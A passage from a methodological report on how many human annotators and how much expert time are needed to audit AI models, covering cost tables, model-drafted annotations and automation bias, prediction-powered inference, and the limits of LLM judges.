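| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
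| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 annotations, almost always with more than 10 annotators per example. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five annotators per example are often too few.

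Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. For accuracy, one or two annotators per example were best on four of the five datasets, in line with the other studies. Total variation needs more annotators per example because one answer can't show how people are split. Suppose people split 60–40 on a comment. With one annotator per comment (K = 1), a model that reproduces this split perfectly will disagree with the sampled person 48% of the time, and a model with the split reversed will disagree 52% of the time. The two models look almost the same, although the second has the majority backwards. With 100 answers per comment, the difference between them is obvious.

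In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give a related explanation for numerical ratings. If the measure only counts which model came closer on each example, a small change in the average human rating usually doesn't change which model that is, so extra raters add little. If the measure is the size of each model's error, even a small change in the average affects the result. With 1,000 examples, they needed at least 25 raters per example to get a significant result on that measure.

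The number of annotators needed also depends on the type of disagreement. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, at least one of them is wrong, and a biopsy can settle it. But when people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the auditor may want to measure the split itself. Even then, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how polarised annotators are, found only marginal gains from adding annotators beyond about 20 per example.

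Pandita and colleagues' high values of K call for some caution. A budget of 1,000 annotations with K = 120 covers only eight comments. Eight were enough in the simulation because Model B's noise affected every comment. A real shortcut may affect one example in fifty, and a sample of eight would probably miss it however many people annotated each example. The best K also depended on the statistic. For total variation, confidence intervals were narrowest with K between 1 and 8, but significance tests worked best with 40 or more. In the simulation, both models also gave K answers per example, whereas an ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations on data collected for the purpose.

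The budgets are probably too low as well, because the simulator treated each annotation as if it came from a new person. In practice the same people annotate many examples. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real annotations, keeping track of who made each one. In the toxic comment data, the same people annotated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of annotations needed to detect the worse model by accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For the average error in the distribution of answers, the budget rose from 500 to 1,000 and the best K from 9 to 20. These increases are rough because the researchers tried only a few budget sizes.

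Annotations by the same person can be correlated, like several photographs of one patient. If ten people each judge 100 examples and their errors have an intraclass correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, so their 1,000 annotations give only as much information as about 170 independent ones. Hiring more people can therefore help even when each example needs only one annotator. If the goal is to compare two models, it also helps to have the same person judge both, as in the translation study.

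### Expert panels

Medical researchers often need a label they can defend for each patient, so they rarely use only one annotator per example (K = 1). They commonly use independent double reading with adjudication, in which two experts examine every case without seeing each other's answers and a third decides the cases where they disagree.

Adjudication can match the accuracy of a three-person vote with fewer readings. Two independent readers who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of cases. If an equally accurate third reader settles those cases, the final label is right 97.2% of the time, the same as with a majority of three, but each case takes an average of 2.18 readings instead of 3. A more experienced adjudicator who is right 95% of the time raises the accuracy to 98.1%. Nobody reviews the 1% of cases on which both readers are wrong, and that share will be larger if they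 tend to make the same mistakes.

*International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure on 21,581 X-rays from 20 countries. Ten experts shared the work, with chest and bone specialists reading only their own type of image. The first two readers disagreed on 4.74% of cases. If each case is one X-ray, the third reader read about 1,020 X-rays, and the whole set took about 44,200 readings instead of the 64,700 needed for three readers per X-ray.

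The labels may have been less than 95% accurate even though the readers rarely disagreed. The readers had no patient histories, CT scans or follow-up results, so both could miss a disease that didn't show clearly on the X-ray. The system under test was also given only the X-rays, and may have missed the same cases. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the system.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues, 2025) shows how experts can err in the same direction. Two senior radiologists independently read 229 CT scans for 16 types of finding, settled their differences by discussion, and could call on a third if they couldn't agree. Four other radiologists read the same scans. Judged against the senior pair's readings, each of the four missed between 470 and 562 findings but reported only 5 to 27 that weren't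 there. A majority vote among the four can't recover a finding that most of them missed. Many of the findings were minor, such as tiny cysts, and the senior readers had only slightly more experience, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in what each group thought worth reporting. The AI system outscored all four radiologists, but that result depends heavily on the judgment of the two senior radiologists.

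Outlines need an extra step because a majority vote can't choose between two different borders. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three physicians independently outlined tumours in 30 brain scans. If at least two marked the same tumour, the reference outline included every pixel that any of them had included. If only one marked it, all three met to decide whether it belonged and where its border was. Two other physicians, working without AI help, had Dice scores of 0.81 and 0.83 against this reference. An AI system that scored 0.82 on these scans would therefore be about as close to the panel as an experienced physician.

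An alignment score depends on how the annotators' outlines are merged. Suppose three dermatologists draw nested outlines of 100, 120 and 150 pixels. The union has 150 pixels, a pixel-by-pixel majority has 120, and the area on which all three agree has 100. If a classifier's evidence fills the 150 pixels, its saliency coverage is 1.00 against the union, 0.80 against the majority and 0.67 against the common area. Hong and colleagues chose the union to avoid leaving out any part of a tumour, which makes sense when planning radiotherapy. In a shortcut audit, though, a single generous outline would cause the same problem with the union as a loose box. A majority outline is safer, and keeping the individual outlines lets the auditor check whether the merging rule changes the result.

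Given what specialists charge, a full panel is hard to justify for an audit that only needs an average, unless a regulator expects one. To estimate mean IoU to within 0.02, the skin-lesion auditor could divide 600 images among several dermatologists, with one outline per image, and get a second outline from a different dermatologist for a random 100. If Dice scores vary as much as Abhishek and colleagues found, those 100 pairs would measure the average Dice score between dermatologists to within about 0.04. The auditor could then get a third opinion on the images where the two outlines barely overlap, and on any image that someone flags as showing a shortcut.

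## What does the annotation cost, and can models draft it?

Some annotation costs grow with the number of annotations and others don't:

total cost = fixed costs + N × K × time per annotation × hourly rate + adjudication

The fixed costs include writing guidelines, training annotators, setting up software and getting permission to show patients' images to outsiders.

Suppose three dermatologists outline every image (K = 3), an outline takes five minutes, and dermatologists charge $200 an hour. Each outline then costs $16.67, and each image costs $50. The table also assumes fixed costs of $10,000, made up of $8,000 for 40 hours of expert time on the guidelines and $2,000 for software and paperwork.

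| Images | Expert hours | Annotation cost | With fixed costs | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $550 |
| 400 | 100 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $75 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 | $50.50 |

With 20 images, the preparation costs ten times as much as the outlines, so a small exploratory audit should skip most of it. With 20,000 images, the fixed costs barely matter, although $10,000 is probably too low an estimate for them. One dermatologist would need more than two years of full-time work to outline every image three times, so the auditor would have to hire and train a team.

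The method of settling disagreements between annotators can change the budget a lot. Suppose two dermatologists outline each of 400 images and disagree badly on 18% of them. If a third dermatologist settles each of those 72 images in five minutes, the total is about $14,500, well below the $20,000 for having three dermatologists outline every image. If three dermatologists instead meet for ten minutes over each disputed image, each meeting costs $100 and the total rises to about $20,500.

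The skin-lesion audit needs far fewer outlines than a full panel would draw. Outlining 600 images once and 100 of them a second time takes 700 outlines, or about 58 hours and $11,700 before fixed costs. Most of that cost comes from estimating mean IoU to within 0.02 rather than 0.05. The wider margin would cut the first set of outlines from 600 to 96, and its cost from $10,000 to $1,600.

### How long annotations take

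The five minutes per outline is an assumption, and an auditor should replace it with a measured time. The auditor can get one by timing the outlining of the first 30 images, which is already needed to estimate the spread of IoU scores.

Researchers have timed several kinds of text annotation. DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in a text, and reported how long it took and what they paid. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed crowd workers on 200 sentences from film reviews, with three workers per sentence.

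*How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) timed eight radiologists as they entered facts from CT reports into a form. For *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a physician marked the statements in radiology reports that rule out a finding, such as "no evidence of dissection".

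| Task | Annotators | Time each | Pay each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark all evidence in a film review | Fluent English speakers | 5 min | About $0.71 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Mark all evidence in a Wikipedia text | Crowd workers | 21 min | $1.50 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Mark all evidence in a medical trial article | Medical professionals | 31 min | $13 | DeYoung and colleagues |
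| Label a sentence as positive or negative | Crowd workers | 141 s | Not given | Joshi and colleagues |
| Mark the evidence, with the label given | Crowd workers | 110 s | Not given | Joshi and colleagues |
| Label the sentence and mark the evidence | Crowd workers | 263 s | Not given | Joshi and colleagues |
| Enter 14 facts from a CT report | Radiologists | 40 s | €0.42 | Fink and colleagues |
| Mark ruled-out findings in a radiology report | Physician | 108 s | Not given | Weng and colleagues |

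A medical article cost about 18 times as much to annotate as a film review, mostly because it was longer. Each article took about six times as long to annotate, and the medical professionals earned about three times as much per hour ($25 against $8.50). If the articles were of average length for their dataset, both groups annotated about 150 words a minute. An auditor can make a first estimate of the cost of annotating text from the length of the documents and the annotators' hourly pay.

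The Wikipedia price is a poor guide because it works out at $4.29 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues say they didn't intend to pay so little, but they hadn't expected the task to take so long. At $15 an hour, the same 21 minutes would cost $5.25. The recorded time may also include periods when a worker had the task open but was doing something else, which could help explain why Joshi and colleagues' workers seemed to need more than two minutes to label a single sentence.

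Joshi and colleagues' comparison between tasks is more useful than their absolute times. Asking for evidence as well as a label nearly doubled the time, from 141 to 263 seconds. But DeYoung and colleagues cite experiments by McDonnell and colleagues in which asking people to justify their labels added little effort, at least for some tasks. Both results are plausible, because someone who has just searched a long document for the deciding passage can highlight it quickly, while someone marking individual words in a sentence has to decide about each word.

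Annotators also differ in speed. At their own average speeds, the fastest of Fink and colleagues' eight radiologists would have needed 23.7 hours to annotate all 2,923 reports, and the slowest 38.7 hours. A budget based on a pilot with one fast annotator could therefore be much too low.

Testing the annotators also takes time. DeYoung and colleagues had each film-review annotator mark six reviews and compared the results with their own annotations. They also required the medical professionals to pass a pilot of three articles. At 31 minutes per article, a three-article pilot for four people takes about six hours.

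### What experts charge

The $13 that DeYoung and colleagues paid to have a medical article annotated would not buy much expert annotation in late 2026. AI developers now hire large numbers of professionals to write test questions and grade model outputs, so an auditor must compete with them for the same people. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

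Much of this work goes through recruitment platforms. Mercor, one of the largest, advertised an average of $86 an hour across all fields in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor's *Medical Expert*, an undated listing, offers $130 to $180 an hour to physicians with at least two years of clinical practice in the United States. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* collects pay reports from physicians who do this work. The median of its 23 responses is $170 an hour, and the range is $100 to $420. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, but its median falls within the range Mercor offers.

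Advertised pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, put the median for medicine and nursing roles on 4 December 2026 at $37 an hour on one platform and $180 on another. The 5,000 hours needed for 20,000 images would cost $185,000 at the lower rate and $900,000 at the higher. But the comparison mixes nurses with doctors, and the platforms hire in different countries, so the cheaper one may not be able to supply dermatologists.

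The $200 in the budget is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a US specialist, especially if a recruiter adds a fee to the expert's pay. A hospital that uses its own staff may pay much less. Fink and colleagues valued their radiologists' time at German salary rates, which works out at about €37 an hour. That rate doesn't include the value of the patient care the radiologists could have provided instead.

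### Expert annotation across a whole dataset

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well models answer health questions, is at the expensive end of annotation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, and that each of its 5,000 conversations has its own physician-written rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, according to TechRound, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion can add as many as 10 points, or subtract points for a harmful or misleading answer.

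Suppose one physician takes half an hour to write a rubric and earns $170 an hour. The 5,000 rubrics would then take 2,500 hours and cost $425,000, without any checking by a second physician. (This is an illustration, not OpenAI's actual bill.)

Grading the answers costs extra for every new model. If a physician needed five minutes to check each answer against its rubric, grading one model would take about 417 hours and cost $71,000. OpenAI avoids this expense by grading with GPT-4.1. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1's judgments agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The experts' work is then mostly a one-off cost, provided the grader remains reliable on newer models' answers.

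OpenAI's successor benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, uses more expert time per example. Physicians wrote the conversations, and three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. If each of three physicians spent half an hour on a rubric, it would cost $255, compared with $85 for one physician. Comparing models with people adds the expense of having people write answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors in OpenAI's comparison had unlimited time and internet access.

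Even this much expert work doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its current models, so the failure rate on them is probably higher than in everyday conversations. An auditor who wants the everyday rate would do better to spend the money annotating a random sample of those conversations.

### Letting a model write the first draft

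A model could reduce the cost by drafting annotations for people to correct, or by doing the easy ones itself. The largest savings so far have been in extracting information from text.

Fink and colleagues compared several ways of labelling 2,923 reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The reports followed a template with 14 fields, including one for whether a clot was present. A simple program read the fields that contained standard phrases and flagged the rest as invalid. In the hybrid workflow, a language model then processed only the flagged fields.

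| Workflow | Reports with all 14 fields correct | Time for all reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 hours | €1,229.50 |
| Simple program | 91.3% | Under 1 second | Not measured |
| Language model alone, average of 22 models | 85.1% | 12.4 hours | €2.60 |
| Program first, then a language model | 98.5% | 1.8 hours | €0.40 |

The savings are very large, but the costs exclude writing and maintaining the program. The accuracy figures are less convincing, because the same program produced the first version of the reference standard. Two senior radiologists corrected the fields it flagged, but nobody checked the others. If the program misread 3% of the reports without flagging anything, a flawless radiologist would score 97%, while the hybrid could score 100%. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that the reference standard may favour the workflows that include the program.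 The table therefore can't establish that the hybrid is more accurate than radiologists.

Weng and colleagues had a better standard for comparison, because people had labelled all 6,000 of their reports, and two physicians had independently labelled 1,000 and agreed with a kappa of 0.957. Labelling 100 reports by hand took three hours. At that speed, the 4,200 reports in the training set would take 126 hours, or 63 if the annotator became twice as fast with practice. GPT-5.3 Chat labelled reports for about $0.018 each, or $76 for the training set. An expert also had to spend an estimated 6 to 12 hours writing and improving the model's instructions.

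At $200 an hour, the labelling would cost $12,600 to $25,200 by hand and roughly $1,300 to $2,500 with the model. But in the 6 to 12 hours needed for the instructions, the physician could have labelled 200 to 400 reports by hand, so an auditor who needs only 384 reports would save little or nothing unless the instructions already existed.

The model's labels were good but not quite as good as people's. GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 of 0.974 on the alert terms that the hospital cared about, such as "fracture" and "tumor", while small models trained on human labels reached 0.982 to 0.985. When Weng and colleagues trained the same small models on labels from language models, their F1 was about 0.04 lower with little training data and 0.02 lower with more.

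These results may not apply to outlines, because the border of a lesion is often a matter of judgment, while the answer to "does the report mention a clot?" is in the text. An auditor can measure the time saved by timing some outlines drawn from scratch and others corrected from a draft.

For some tasks, human correction may no longer improve a draft. In OpenAI's tests for HealthBench, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, according to The Decoder, the newest models' unedited answers scored higher than physicians' answers. But an audit compares the model with a human record, so it still needs annotators' independent judgment even if a drafting model outperforms them.

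### How drafts influence annotators

When annotators correct a draft, the draft affects what they see and believe. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* by having nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI system and once without. Half of the scans had at least one false mark.

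The marks cut the radiologists' average reading time by 24%, from 179 to 136 seconds, and raised the share of real aneurysms they detected from 88% to 97%.

But false marks made the radiologists more suspicious of healthy vessels, and the effect was largest among the least experienced. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked places "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Among board-certified radiologists without long experience in brain imaging, the number fell from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance. Among the three most experienced readers, it stayed at 19.

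The design may have made the influence stronger than in normal work. Kim and colleagues first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust in the software, and told them to look at its marks before the original scan. But an annotator who corrects drafts also sees the machine's version first. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up even an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences.

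The experiment focused on false marks rather than on aneurysms the software missed. In a shortcut audit, artifacts that the draft misses matter just as much as false marks. If a draft labels an image "no artifact present", the annotator has no mark to question and may not look for a ruler at the edge. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers assumed the software was built to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss.

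Written explanations can influence people too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to everyday questions on a five-point scale. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had written arguments for and against each answer. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people who saw one or both arguments and compared them with earlier ratings from people who saw neither.

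An argument against an answer lowered its average rating by 0.94 points on questions about social situations and by 0.76 on general common-sense questions. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may have made people doubt it.

Even with both arguments shown, the ratings of correct answers were still 0.75 and 0.65 points lower than with no arguments. Adding a warning or a counterargument beside a draft may therefore be a poor remedy. For the skin-lesion audit, it would be safer to show dermatologists a draft outline without text explaining why the area looks suspicious.

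Drafts also make agreement between annotators, the usual check on annotation quality, less reliable. Two dermatologists who correct the same draft will tend to produce similar outlines even if the draft is wrong, because both may leave the same mistake in place.

### When the drafter shares the model's fault

Random mistakes in model-drafted annotations add noise to an audit, but mistakes that the audited model also makes are worse because they can hide its faults.

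Suppose a skin-lesion classifier relies on an artifact beside the lesion in 100 of 1,000 images. A second model drafts the lesion outlines, and 60 of the 1,000 are too wide and include whatever is next to the lesion. Dermatologists correct 30 of these and accept the other 30. If one of those 30 accepted outlines includes the artifact, the artifact becomes part of the "human" evidence, and the classifier's use of it looks legitimate.

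| | Drafting errors fall at random | Drafting errors fall where the classifier has its fault |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines that are too wide | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, on images where the classifier relies on an artifact | 6 | 60 |
| Faults still hidden after correction | 3 | 30 |
| Measured rate of the fault (true rate 10%) | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Both drafters are right on 94% of the images, but an auditor using the second would miss ten times as many faults. The auditor therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which one is safe. In the extreme case, an auditor might draft the outlines from the classifier's own saliency maps. If the dermatologists changed nothing, the alignment score would be perfect whatever parts of the image the classifier had used.

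A model trained on another model's labels can learn its mistakes. Weng and colleagues reviewed 29 examples that a small model got wrong when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels but right when trained on human labels. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake in 13 of them. An auditor who checked the small model against GPT-5.3 Chat's uncorrected labels would have counted those 13 errors as correct answers.

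Choosing a drafter from a different developer helps only if the two models have different weaknesses. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four small models from different families whether an image would persuade people of a given message. People had found about half of the images persuasive, but all four models said yes more often, to between roughly two thirds and nearly all of the images.

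Lee and colleagues trace much of this to a shortcut, in which the models treat any object related to the message as evidence that the image is persuasive. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model cited the coffee machine in a picture that people had found unpersuasive. If one of these models drafted evidence annotations for an audit of another, it might well mark the coffee machine, and the audited model's shortcut would look like good reasoning.

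An auditor can draft annotations for text with a word list instead of a model, which avoids the shortcuts a model may have learned. Joshi and colleagues used lists of positive and negative words to mark evidence in film reviews automatically, though to train models rather than audit them. Models trained with these marks handled other kinds of reviews about as well as models trained with people's marks, but the word lists mostly did not help on tests of specific language skills. A list also makes different mistakes from a trained model. For example, it will mark "good" in "not good", but an annotator can learn to watch for that.

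### Checking the drafts with a blind subsample

An auditor can find out what people miss when they correct drafts by having annotators outline some of the images from scratch. These images must be chosen at random, and the annotators must not see the drafts or know what the model under audit used. The auditor then compares these blind outlines with the corrected drafts for the same images.

In the worse of the two examples above, the drafts hide a fault in 3% of all images. A blind subsample of 100 images has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. Measuring the 3% to within 3 percentage points takes about 124 images if each has both a blind outline and a corrected draft. If the blind outlines and the drafts were on separate sets of images, each set would need about 660, because differences between the images would add to the uncertainty.

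Kim and colleagues' experiment is a useful model for this comparison. They had the same radiologists read each scan with and without AI marks, an average of 45 days apart, and varied which scans had the marks in the first session. Using the same people keeps differences between annotators out of the comparison. If the auditor can't wait that long, different dermatologists can draw the blind outlines. Some of the differences will then be ordinary disagreement between dermatologists, so the auditor also needs two blind outlines for a few images to measure that disagreement.

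A small artifact may barely change the average IoU between blind and drafted outlines, so the auditor should also look at the areas that only the drafted outlines include and check whether the classifier used them. In the example, replacing the drafted outlines with the blind ones would lower the alignment scores on the affected images.

The check uses up some of the money that drafting saves. At five minutes each and $200 an hour, 124 blind outlines cost about $2,070. If drafts cut the time per outline by 24%, as in the aneurysm study, the skin-lesion auditor would save about $2,420 on 600 outlines and keep $350 after paying for the blind subsample. For an audit of that size, drawing every outline from scratch is simpler and safer. With 20,000 images outlined once each, the same 24% cut would save about $80,600, and the blind subsample would still cost about $2,070.

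Drafting is worthwhile for a smaller audit if correcting an outline is much faster than drawing one. If each correction took two minutes instead of five, the auditor would save $6,000 on the 600 outlines, or nearly $4,000 after paying for the check. If the blind outlines then revealed hidden faults, the auditor could discard the drafts, or keep them and use the blind subsample to correct the overall estimate.

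## How far can model judgments and selective sampling reduce human labelling?

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that corrects many cheap machine judgments with a small random sample of human ones. Most examples need no human annotation with this method, whereas a drafting model speeds up each human annotation. The machine judgments might come from a segmentation model that outlines lesions, or from an LLM judge, a large language model that grades outputs in place of a person.

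Say an auditor wants the average quality of 2,000 treatment plans on a five-point scale. An LLM judge rates all 2,000, and its average is 4.1. Dermatologists rate a random 100 of them without seeing the judge's ratings, and their average is 3.7. On those same 100 plans the judge's average is 4.2, so it is too generous by 0.5. The corrected average for all 2,000 plans is 4.1 − 0.5 = 3.6. In general:

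corrected average = machine average over all examples + average of (human score − machine score) over the random subsample

The dermatologists' own average of 3.7 is also a fair estimate, but the judge rated their 100 plans slightly higher than the rest (4.2 against 4.1), which suggests that those plans happened to be slightly better. The correction partly adjusts for this. It also works if the judge's ratings are too high, because the subsample shows by how much. The subsample has to be random, though, because the judge's error on the 100 shortest plans, for example, might be quite different from its error on the other 1,900.

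A judge whose ratings are mostly noise would make the estimate worse, so newer versions of the method give the machine scores a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (machine average over all examples − machine average over the subsample)

With λ = 1, this is the same formula as before. With λ = 0, it excludes the judge's scores and gives the dermatologists' 3.7. The software estimates the best value of λ from the examples that have both scores.

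*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the problem as a two-stage design. The judge rates every example, people then rate a random subset, and the final estimate includes the human ratings. Kim contrasts this with the common practice of collecting some human ratings, showing that the judge agrees with them, and then reporting the judge's ratings alone. The two-stage estimate is valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly, because the auditor set each example's chance of human review and so knows it exactly.

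### Why the savings depend on correlation

Let N be the number of examples that people annotate, M the number that the machine scores, σ² the variance of the human scores, and ρ the correlation between human and machine scores. Then ρ² is the share of the variance in human scores that a straight-line prediction from the machine scores explains.

With the best weight, the two parts of that variation affect the estimate differently. The machine scores cover the predictable part on all M examples, so it adds only ρ²σ²/M to the variance of the estimate. Only human labels can supply the rest, and there are N of those:

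variance = ρ²σ²/M + (1 − ρ²)σ²/N

If N* is the number of examples an auditor would need with human labels alone, the variance to match is σ²/N*. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives:

N = N*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²N*/M)

As M grows, the denominator approaches 1 and N approaches N*(1 − ρ²), so no number of machine scores can reduce N below that value.

In Kim's example, the auditor would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 machine ratings, the auditor needs N = 60/0.93, or about 65, human ratings for an effective sample size of 200. With 400 machine ratings the auditor would need about 93 human ones, and with an unlimited number, 60. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) found in simulations that the gains level off at about 10 to 20 machine scores per human label, so there is little reason to run a judge on millions of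 examples.

They also planned three biomedical studies with real data and compared the number of human labels needed with and without a model's predictions. These are their results with the model that saved the most labels in each study:

| Quantity to estimate | Machine-scored examples | ρ² | Labels without the model | Labels with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two cell types | 500 | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
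| Average blood pressure | 2,000 | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 10,000 | Under 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

With a ρ² of 0.98, the floor in the cell study is about 16 labels, but the pool of 500 machine scores is too small to get anywhere near it.

The melanoma result matters more for a shortcut audit. The model was reasonably good, with an 83% chance of ranking a random melanoma above a random benign lesion, yet it saved only 38 labels. Melanomas made up 1.8% of the images, and a high ρ² is hard to reach when the thing being counted is that rare. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both faulty and sound images has a ρ² of 0.64 if half the images are faulty. If 2% are faulty, its ρ² is 0.12, because most of the images it flags are false alarms, and it would save about an eighth of the human labels.

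### How good the judge has to be

Arawjo derived rules of thumb from simulations of this method. A judge becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each human label is as informative as roughly 1.5 labels without the judge. At 0.6, each is as informative as about 2.3. Below 0.2, Arawjo recommends analysing the human labels alone, because the gain is too small to justify the trouble. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition (for example, per model in a comparison).

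The auditor has to guess ρ² before collecting the labels, usually from a pilot, and small pilots estimate it imprecisely. If a pilot of 30 examples gives a ρ² of 0.40, the standard 95% interval for a correlation puts the true value between about 0.12 and 0.65. In Kim's example, the auditor would need about 180 human ratings at the low end of that range and about 75 at the high end. A wrong guess can make the margin of error wider than planned, though it doesn't bias the final estimate. Planning with a value near the low end is safer when it would be difficult to get more labels from the experts later.

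The auditor can't also use the pilot examples to improve the judge. If they read the disagreements, rewrite the judge's instructions and then use the same examples for the correction, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning the judge on a separate set of examples.

### An illustration with mean IoU

The same arithmetic works for alignment scores. The skin-lesion auditor needed 600 outlines to estimate mean IoU to within 0.02. Suppose a segmentation model now outlines the lesion in all 21,804 archive photographs, at almost no cost. (The numbers here are invented to show the steps.)

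1. Software compares the classifier's saliency map with the machine-drawn outline in every photograph. The mean IoU is 0.34.
2. Dermatologists outline the lesions in a random subsample, without seeing the machine's outlines.
3. On the subsample, mean IoU is 0.29 with the dermatologists' outlines and 0.33 with the machine's, a difference of −0.04.
4. The corrected mean IoU for the archive is 0.34 − 0.04 = 0.30.

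The size of the subsample depends on ρ², which here measures how closely the two IoU scores track each other from photograph to photograph. At the earlier price of $16.67 per outline:

| ρ² between human and machine IoU | Dermatologists' outlines | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No machine outlines | 600 | $10,000 |
| 0.2 | 483 | $8,050 |
| 0.4 | 365 | $6,080 |
| 0.7 | 184 | $3,070 |
| 0.9 | 62 | $1,030 |

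There is some reason to expect a high correlation, because both scores use the same saliency map. When the map misses the lesion completely, both scores are near zero however carefully anyone drew the border. The correlation would be lower if most maps landed partly on the lesion, because the exact border would then matter more. Budgeting for 184 outlines would be premature before measuring ρ² on this classifier and saliency method.

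The machine's outlines may be too wide in the same photographs where the classifier relies on a ruler. The dermatologists draw their outlines independently instead of correcting the machine's drafts, so these mistakes lower ρ² and make the audit more expensive but don't bias the mean.

However, the correction applies only to the average, not to individual outlines, so an auditor who sorts all 21,804 photographs by machine IoU could still overlook the ones with rulers. If the machine mishandles one photograph in 200, a subsample of 184 has about a 40% chance of containing no such photographs.

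Model judgments also save less in a small audit. For a margin of 0.05 the auditor needed only 96 outlines, and a ρ² of 0.7 would reduce that to 29, just under Arawjo's recommended minimum of 30. This would save about $1,100, but setting up and checking a segmentation model could easily cost more.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when two models are compared on the same inputs, the share of human annotation saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and machine score *differences*. A judge may be good at telling easy photographs from hard ones, which gives it a high ρ² for either model's average, but poor at telling which model did better on a given photograph. The auditor should therefore calculate ρ² from the differences before relying on the judge for a comparison.

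Because the correlation is squared, its sign does not affect the saving. Gao and colleagues point out that even a metric that correlates negatively with human judgment can save labels, since the weight λ can be negative.

### Why high agreement doesn't establish low bias

The rate at which a judge agrees with people doesn't show whether its mistakes favour the model, though researchers often report this rate to justify using a judge on its own. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers overstates the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points if all its mistakes favour the model, and understates it by 10 points if they all go against the model.

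The direction of a judge's error can also differ from one model to the next. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out how this affects rankings. With 90% agreement, a judge might overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true gap exceeds 20 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most. For two models 2 points apart, agreement would have to be above 99% for both to guarantee the right order.

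A judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 others, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 others. If the auditor uses the judge's answers as the answer key, each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake. Model A therefore scores 95% and model B scores 85%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 95%.

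That case is artificial because both models correctly answer every question the judge does, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version with real models. They used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, to grade the MMLU answers of the ten models with the highest scores on that test as of July 2024. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

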